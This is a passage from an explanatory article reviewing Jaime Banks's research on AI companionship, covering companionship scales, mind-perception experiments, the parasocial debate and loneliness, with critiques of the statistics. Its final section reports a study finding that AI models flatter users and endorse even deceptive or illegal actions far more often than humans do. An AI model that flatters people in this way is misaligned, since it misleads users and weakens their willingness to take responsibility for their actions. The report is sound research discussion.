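One participant liked being able to use "industry speak," while another complained that ChatGPT seemed to have forgotten that their story was a fantasy. The other three themes came up only when people explained how their understanding differed from the AI's. They said that it had technical limits, that they were suspicious of its answers, or that it lacked human abilities, such as asking whether it had answered the question.

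Satisfaction with the result is a questionable part of shared understanding, because a person can get the answer they want from a calculator without feeling understood, and a friend who understands them perfectly can still give useless advice. The study's design may have encouraged participants to conflate the two, since they began by picking a conversation that had gone well or badly.

Liang and Banks based a questionnaire on these themes and published it in *Perceived Shared Understanding Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, in the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, in 2025. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) counts the questionnaire among the validated measures in this area and distinguishes it from a measure of how predictable an AI seems. The distinction is sensible, because someone might feel that a chatbot understands them without being able to predict what it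 will say next.

### Does it help to see the AI as someone?

Many Soulmate users felt that they had lost someone. In her largest project at Syracuse, Banks is studying whether seeing a companion as someone is also what makes it beneficial. The National Science Foundation awarded $600,000 for the project, "Mind Perception in AI Companionship: Testing the Assumptions of Social Theories." Banks leads it with Caleb Carr, a communication professor at Illinois State University. Zhixin Li, a doctoral student at Syracuse, supports their work. Securing the grant took two years, according to Syracuse University's *iSchool Professor Jaime Banks Secures $600,000 NSF Grant*.

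The university gave the project's length as four years in that announcement but as three in January 2025, and it is unclear which is correct. Either way, the grant should still be running in December 2026, because the announcement came after April 2024. In October 2026, *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) credited the grant under award number 2401591.

The "assumptions" in the project's title are about what companionship requires. On one view, a companion must be someone who can choose to keep you company and enjoy it, so people must at least see a mind in a machine before it can be a companion to them. On another, people apply social habits to machines without thinking, as when they thank a voice assistant they would never call a person. If such habits are enough for companionship, it shouldn't matter much whether users see a mind in the machine.

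Banks told Syracuse University that knowing whether benefits such as reduced loneliness are tied to perceiving a companion as someone would help people design safer and more beneficial technology. Comparing existing users wouldn't show whether seeing a mind in a companion makes people less lonely. Even if users who see a mind in their companion are less lonely, they may have come to see one because the companion comforted them.

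An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could give 400 lonely people the same companion for two months, describing it to half of them as a being with feelings and to the other half as a text generator. If the first group saw more of a mind in it and became less lonely than the second, that would be evidence that perceiving a mind helps. It wouldn't be conclusive, since a warm description might comfort people without changing what they believe about the companion's mind.

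Banks and Li's October 2026 experiment was preliminary and much smaller, with 46 people recruited at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum. Only two regularly used an AI companion. Each participant read a description of Jackie, a Replika companion the researchers had created, and then chatted with it for 15 minutes. Half read that Jackie's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion," and the other half read that Jackie was engineered to simulate social functions without any mind or emotion.

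Afterwards, participants rated Jackie's potential as a companion from 1 to 7 on two dimensions adapted from a scale Banks had developed for machine companionship. Ratings were mostly low. Connective coordination, the sense of being together and in sync, averaged 2.55, and eudaimonic exchange, the sense that the relationship inspires or improves you, averaged 3.29.

People who had read that Jackie had a mind gave higher ratings for connective coordination, but the description made no clear difference to eudaimonic exchange. Banks and Li report a gap of 0.42 points in connective coordination, which is probably a mistake. They give the "mindless" group an average of 2.55, the same as the overall average, which can't be right if the other group was equally large and scored higher. The paper's other figures give a gap of about 0.85.

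A larger gap makes the result more interesting, but it is one result from 46 people and only just statistically significant by the usual threshold. It is also unclear how much the descriptions changed what people believed. The two groups differed by an amount that could be due to chance: 12 of the 23 people who had read that Jackie had a mind later agreed with a description of Jackie as a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 of the other 23.

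Banks and Li also looked at what participants believed about AI before they read about Jackie. Those who thought AI can feel tended to rate Jackie higher for connective coordination, and those who thought it can think and plan tended to rate Jackie higher for eudaimonic exchange. Banks and Li suggest that there are two paths to companionship, one through seeing the AI as able to feel and one through seeing it as able to act. But people who rated Jackie highly on one dimension usually did so on the other (the correlation was 0.78), so the evidence for two paths rests on fairly small differences in a small sample.

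From what they call an exploratory analysis, Banks and Li suggest that AI companions may mostly help people who are already doing well. The link between seeing AI as able to think and rating Jackie high for eudaimonic exchange appeared stronger among people who found more meaning in their lives. I would put very little weight on this, because even this result, the strongest of eight such tests, was not statistically significant.

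Some laws require companion apps to remind users that they are talking to an AI. The researchers also question these reminders, arguing that users might lose some of the benefit if the reminders make a companion seem mindless. That is possible, but the experiment measured first impressions among people who mostly had no companion, not whether anyone benefited. The researchers asked about loneliness only beforehand, so the project's main question is still open.

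Questionnaires can also mislead because people may treat a machine as if it had a mind and then deny that it has one when asked. Banks and Jianghui Li (2026), in *Lexical Indicators of Mind Perception in Human-AI Companionship*, tried to get around this by studying how people talk about companions in Reddit forums devoted to AI. They examined which topics appeared alongside words that signal a perceived mind, and identified a small set of words that could serve as reasonable markers. Some of these words were linked to debates about whether such companionship is authentic. This makes them hard to interpret, since a person who says his companion "feels" something and a critic who denies it both use the same word.

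## Measuring machine companionship and arguing about it, 2025 to 2026

The Soulmate users had lost a companionship that mattered to them, but researchers had no agreed definition of machine companionship and no standard way to measure it. Banks and Li (2025) reviewed what other scholars had meant by the term in *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*. The *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* published the review in 2026.

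### What counts as companionship

In October 2024 Banks and Li searched for work published since 2017, the year Replika came out. They got 5,708 results and kept 71 works after removing duplicates and anything off topic. Robots and voice assistants featured in more of these than AI companions did.

Only 31 of the 71 studies defined companionship or a related idea such as friendship or attachment, and only four defined companionship by name. Researchers measured more than 50 different things, most often intimacy, attachment and trust. Two studies could therefore both report on companionship even if one asked whether people trust a voice assistant and the other asked whether they love it. The largest group of questionnaires came from research on human relationships, and often nobody had checked that they worked for relationships with machines.

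Banks and Li define machine companionship as a connection between a person and a machine that is coordinated, continues over time, feels good to the person and is "autotelic," or valued for itself. Suppose Walter talks to an AI companion about old films every evening. There is a connection because both take part, though they needn't contribute equally. It is coordinated because they talk, do things together or just keep each other company. It continues over time, so one evening wouldn't be enough. It is subjectively positive if Walter feels good about the companion, himself, or their current or future conversations. It is autotelic if he talks to the companion because he enjoys it, rather than for a practical purpose such as getting help with his taxes.

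Banks and Li's definition requires only Walter to feel positive about the relationship, so the machine can count as his companion even if it doesn't enjoy his company. They acknowledge that machines can't choose to enter or leave these relationships and, as far as we know, don't experience them. They left authenticity out of the definition because they consider it mostly an ontological or moral matter.

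The definition closely resembles their search criteria. They had looked for work on relationships that last, involve interaction, feel positive and have value in themselves, and had excluded work on purely practical uses. They considered replacing "autotelic" (valued for its own sake) with a broader element that allowed practical motives, which were common in the literature, but kept it partly because of their "intuitive attachment to purist notions of friendship."

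### Twelve statements

In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) turned the definition into a questionnaire, which *Computers in Human Behavior* published in 2026. She and another scholar wrote 54 statements covering the five parts of the definition, then cut them to 44 after four experts reviewed them. Each statement began with "My connection with" and the name of the respondent's AI, and respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

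The first sample was 467 people who said they used AI for social purposes, mostly recruited in the US and UK. They pasted in two conversations to show that they had a companion. On average they spent 5.5 hours a week with it. About 41 percent described it as a friend, partner or other close relation, and 31 percent as something like an adviser, mentor or therapist. Three quarters named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and a fifth named a dedicated companion app.

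One companion was reportedly 533 months old, which would date it to about 1981. This is presumably a typing error, but it is a reason to be wary of Banks's finding that the age of a relationship made no difference to people's scores.

Banks used exploratory factor analysis, a method similar to the one used to build the avatar scale, to sort the statements into groups. She dropped any statement that fitted only weakly into a group or fitted into more than one. After three rounds, 12 statements remained in two groups. She named one Eudaimonic Exchange, after Aristotle's word for human flourishing, and the other Connective Coordination.

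| Dimension | "My connection with" the AI... | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Eudaimonic Exchange | makes me better; is inspiring; is fulfilling; is satisfying; is collaborative; is meaningful in my life; is a purposeful exchange | 5.32 |
| Connective Coordination | is a strong bond; involves mutual care; involves experiencing things together; means focusing on one another; involves just being in each other's presence | 4.25 |

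Suppose Nadia plans her novel with ChatGPT and tells it about her day. Her answers average 6.0 on the seven Eudaimonic Exchange statements and 3.0 on the five Connective Coordination statements. Compared with most people in the sample, she feels that the relationship improves her more but that the bond is weaker. Banks gives no score above which a person counts as having a companion.

The questionnaire covers some parts of the definition much better than others. Banks started with nine statements about how the relationship unfolds over time, but the final version includes none of them. It includes only one of the 12 statements about the relationship's value in itself, "is meaningful in my life."

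Banks also asked people how much agency and experience they saw in their AI. Those who scored high on Eudaimonic Exchange tended to see more agency, while those who scored high on Connective Coordination tended to see much more experience and somewhat more agency. The later experiment with Jackie showed a similar split. The data are correlational, so they can't show whether people feel close to an AI because it seems to have feelings, or the reverse.

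She then gave the 12 statements to a second sample of 249 people. Connective Coordination was no longer linked to perceived agency, which if anything makes the split clearer. People whose need for closeness was satisfied scored higher only on Connective Coordination in the first sample, but on both dimensions in the second. General-purpose chatbots had scored slightly higher than companion apps on Eudaimonic Exchange in the first sample, but that difference disappeared in the second.

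The two-part model fitted the second sample reasonably well on two standard measures but less well on a third, the root mean square error of approximation. Its error was 0.098, which Banks calls adequate but not ideal. Lower is better, and many researchers would want it below 0.08. People who scored high on one dimension usually scored high on the other (the correlation was 0.77), so she tested whether a single dimension would fit just as well. It fitted clearly worse. The paper gives the single dimension's error as 1.015, which must be a mistake, but its other figures imply about 0.17. The worse fit is good evidence for two dimensions, despite their close correlation.

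### Useful, or valued for itself

People who scored high on Eudaimonic Exchange, meaning they felt more inspired and fulfilled, were much more inclined to say they used the AI because it was effective and efficient. Banks had expected them to be less interested in what they could get out of it. Connective Coordination had a weak negative relationship with practical motives.

Banks looked at how the two scores combined with her other measures and found two patterns. In what she calls the socioinstrumental pattern, people score high on both dimensions, feel that the AI gives them companionship and have strong practical motives. In the autotelic pattern, Connective Coordination is high relative to Eudaimonic Exchange. People see the AI as able to feel, think of it as overlapping with themselves, feel that their need for closeness is met and have weaker practical motives. Walter would fit the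 autotelic pattern, while someone who relies on ChatGPT as both a friend and a career coach would fit the socioinstrumental one.

Banks did not sort anyone into groups, so these are patterns in the scores rather than two kinds of people. She also lowered the usual threshold for interpreting them from 0.30 to 0.232 so that the weakest link between Eudaimonic Exchange and the patterns would count. The two samples may agree better than she reports. She says the weights of the two dimensions differ between samples, but she seems to have compared correlations from the first with another kind of coefficient from the second, since some of the second set are larger than 1, which correlations cannot be. Coefficients of the same kind are nearly identical in the two samples.

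The socioinstrumental pattern led Banks to question her own definition. These people said the AI gave them companionship, but their motives were largely practical, so the relationship was hardly autotelic. She concluded that the definition should at least allow for self-interest, much as she and Li had considered doing in the review. This seems right, because people can be useful to each other and still be friends. But the sample may exaggerate how practical these relationships are. People choose ChatGPT for many reasons, and a sample made up mostly of Replika users might resemble Walter more closely.

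### Are these relationships parasocial?

Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025, with a definition that covers bonds with celebrities, fictional characters and AI. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Banks (2026) argues that the word doesn't fit conversational AI at all. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how audiences come to feel they know people on screen. They called such encounters one-sided, controlled by the performer and incapable of mutual development.

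Banks defines reciprocity as an exchange in which each side's contribution depends on the other's. The two sides don't have to be equal, and neither needs to have intentions. If a user tells his AI companion that his knee hurts, its next message depends on what he said, and his next message depends on its reply. A newsreader, by contrast, says goodnight whether or not anyone at home answers. Banks concludes that the relationship with an AI companion is real and social even though one participant is synthetic. She had made a similar case for avatars in 2015, but it is stronger for chatbots because an avatar doesn't compose replies.

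Unlike most of her work, this argument is about what machines do as well as how people perceive them. It doesn't depend on machines having minds. Banks says the exchange is social "independent of either agent's inner states," and anyone can check from a chat log that the machine responds.

Critics reply that a system with no feelings can answer Walter but can't care about his knee, and that most people want a friend who cares back. The sociologist Margaret Archer, whom Banks and Li cite in their review, argues that machines can't take part in authentic friendship because they lack subjectivity. The Straits Times' *A fake friend* (2025) adds that these relationships require no commitment or vulnerability, since a user can delete or reset the companion without having to forgive it or make up.

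Banks answers three versions of the objection. The first is that the relationship is too unequal, and she replies that many human relationships are unequal too, such as those between parents and children. The second is that it rests on a fiction. She replies that users know they are talking to a machine, and that we can't be certain what goes on in anyone else's mind. The third is that users only project feelings onto the AI, and she replies that people also project feelings onto their dogs without anyone calling that parasocial. She adds that users often put a lot of effort into these relationships and feel responsible for keeping the companion going.

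The comparison with dogs doesn't help her much, because a dog very probably has feelings, even if people may misread them. The point about other minds doesn't help much either. We can't be certain that a friend feels anything, but we have far better reasons to think so than to think ChatGPT does.

Still, Banks is right that Horton and Wohl's concept doesn't describe something that answers back. But her definition of reciprocity is so undemanding that a vending machine arguably meets it. She admits that it is minimal and considers this a strength, because human relationships often fail stricter definitions. Yet it can't settle whether the relationship is one-sided in the way that worries critics, who could accept everything she says about messages and still hold that, as far as anyone knows, only the human feels affection.

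Banks's own description of users complicates the argument about fiction. In a podcast interview (The Road to Accountable AI, *Jaime Banks*), she compared what they do to the willing suspension of disbelief in watching a movie. A movie audience's relationship with the characters is a standard example of a parasocial one. Both accounts could be true, since a person can have a real exchange with a partner who is partly make-believe.

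Banks also thinks the word "parasocial" does harm. She argues that it leads researchers to overlook how people set boundaries with an AI or repair trust in it, and that it encourages others to dismiss users' experiences as unreal. She quotes a Wisconsin lawmaker who warned that children might form "dangerous parasocial relationships with AI chatbots." There is evidence that people look down on those with AI companions, but Banks doesn't show that the word causes this, and people would probably find it odd to marry a chatbot whatever scholars called the relationship.

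Banks doesn't claim that a social relationship must be safe. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companion products can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. A real exchange may be riskier than an imagined one, because a company can't do this very effectively with a character who never answers.

### Loneliness

Banks concluded that neither the socioinstrumental nor the autotelic pattern is linked to loneliness, despite a common fear that AI companions make people lonelier by replacing human company. In her first sample, people who scored high on Eudaimonic Exchange were slightly less lonely, but the two companionship scores together accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in loneliness. She found no link in the second sample.

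This doesn't show that companions have no effect. If the loneliest people became the most attached to their companions, and talking to the companions reduced their loneliness to the level of other users, a single survey would find no link even though the companions had helped a great deal. A survey could miss a harmful effect in the same way if the least lonely people became the most attached. Everyone in both samples used AI socially, so Banks couldn't compare them with people who didn't.

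Another problem is that the definition of companionship requires the relationship to feel positive, so a user who feels trapped by a companion and can't stop talking to it may get a low score. Some of the people critics worry about most would then appear in the data as having little companionship.

Studies that examine effects more directly have conflicting findings. In their October 2026 paper on Jackie, Banks and Li cite work by De Freitas and colleagues as evidence that companions can reduce loneliness, at least temporarily, about as much as talking to a person does. They also cite a 2026 paper by Folk and Dunn in *Psychological Science* as evidence that turning to AI for company can worsen loneliness. On general well-being, they cite one 2026 study that points to improvement and another, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, that points to decline.

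These findings may be compatible. A conversation could make someone less lonely that night, even if a year of such conversations left them with fewer friends. The effects could also depend on the user. Banks questioned each person only once, so her surveys can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Her experiment with Jackie included a test of whether lonely people are more willing than others to treat an AI as a potential companion if it seems to have a mind. Loneliness made almost no difference, but the experiment was small and could easily have missed a modest effect.

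### Panic, blame and flattery

"Wireborn" is slang for an AI that exists only as data. People use it to humanize their companions, as in "My Wireborn Husband," according to Orbital Operations' *Wireborn Vs Clanker* (2025). Banks and Jessica Szczuka wrote an editorial called "Don't Panic About the Wireborn," which the Syracuse University iSchool listed in spring 2026 as accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Banks cites the editorial in *Ghosting the Machine* when she says that loneliness, suicide and "AI psychosis" are not the norm among users, and that the causal evidence about them is mixed or limited.

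This is a fair warning against judging all users by the worst cases. But an outcome can be far from the norm and still matter a lot. If ten million people had companions and one in 10,000 came to serious harm, that would be a thousand people. Limited evidence that companions cause harm also doesn't show that they are safe, especially when the technology is so new.

Banks takes the risks seriously. In April 2026 she spoke at the Cambridge Disinformation Summit on a panel called "Potential Systemic Risks from Para- and Machine-Social Relationships." The title distinguishes between two kinds of relationship that she wants people to stop confusing. According to The Road to Accountable AI, she prefers policy decisions based on data to moral panic and has suggested an "AI user's Bill of Rights" for companion services. Soulmate's closure shows why such rights might be useful. For example, users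 could have a right to advance notice and a copy of their companion's memories, without anyone having to settle whether the companion had a mind.

She has also returned to the question of blame that she studied with Ray. At two conferences in 2026, she presented research on how people perceive bad behavior by AI. With Bowman and Rachel Saladino, she has examined whether humanizing language affects these moral judgments. When a chatbot invents a court case, for instance, we can say that it "hallucinated" or made a prediction error. People might blame the chatbot if the wording suggests a mind that has gone wrong, but blame its maker if the wording suggests a faulty product. Banks and Li drew on this research when they wrote the two descriptions of Jackie.

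Banks's 2026 book chapter, "AI Sycophancy as Social-Moral Behavior," is about AI that flatters people or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. Across three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for their actions.

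Sycophancy is a particular problem for Banks's companionship scale because it includes the statements that the connection "makes me better" and "is fulfilling." Suppose Nadia quarrels with her sister and ChatGPT assures her that she was right. She might feel wiser and better supported and give both statements a 7, yet become less likely to apologize. Her score would accurately reflect how she experiences the relationship, but a researcher would need other evidence, such as her sister's account, to find out whether it had made her better.
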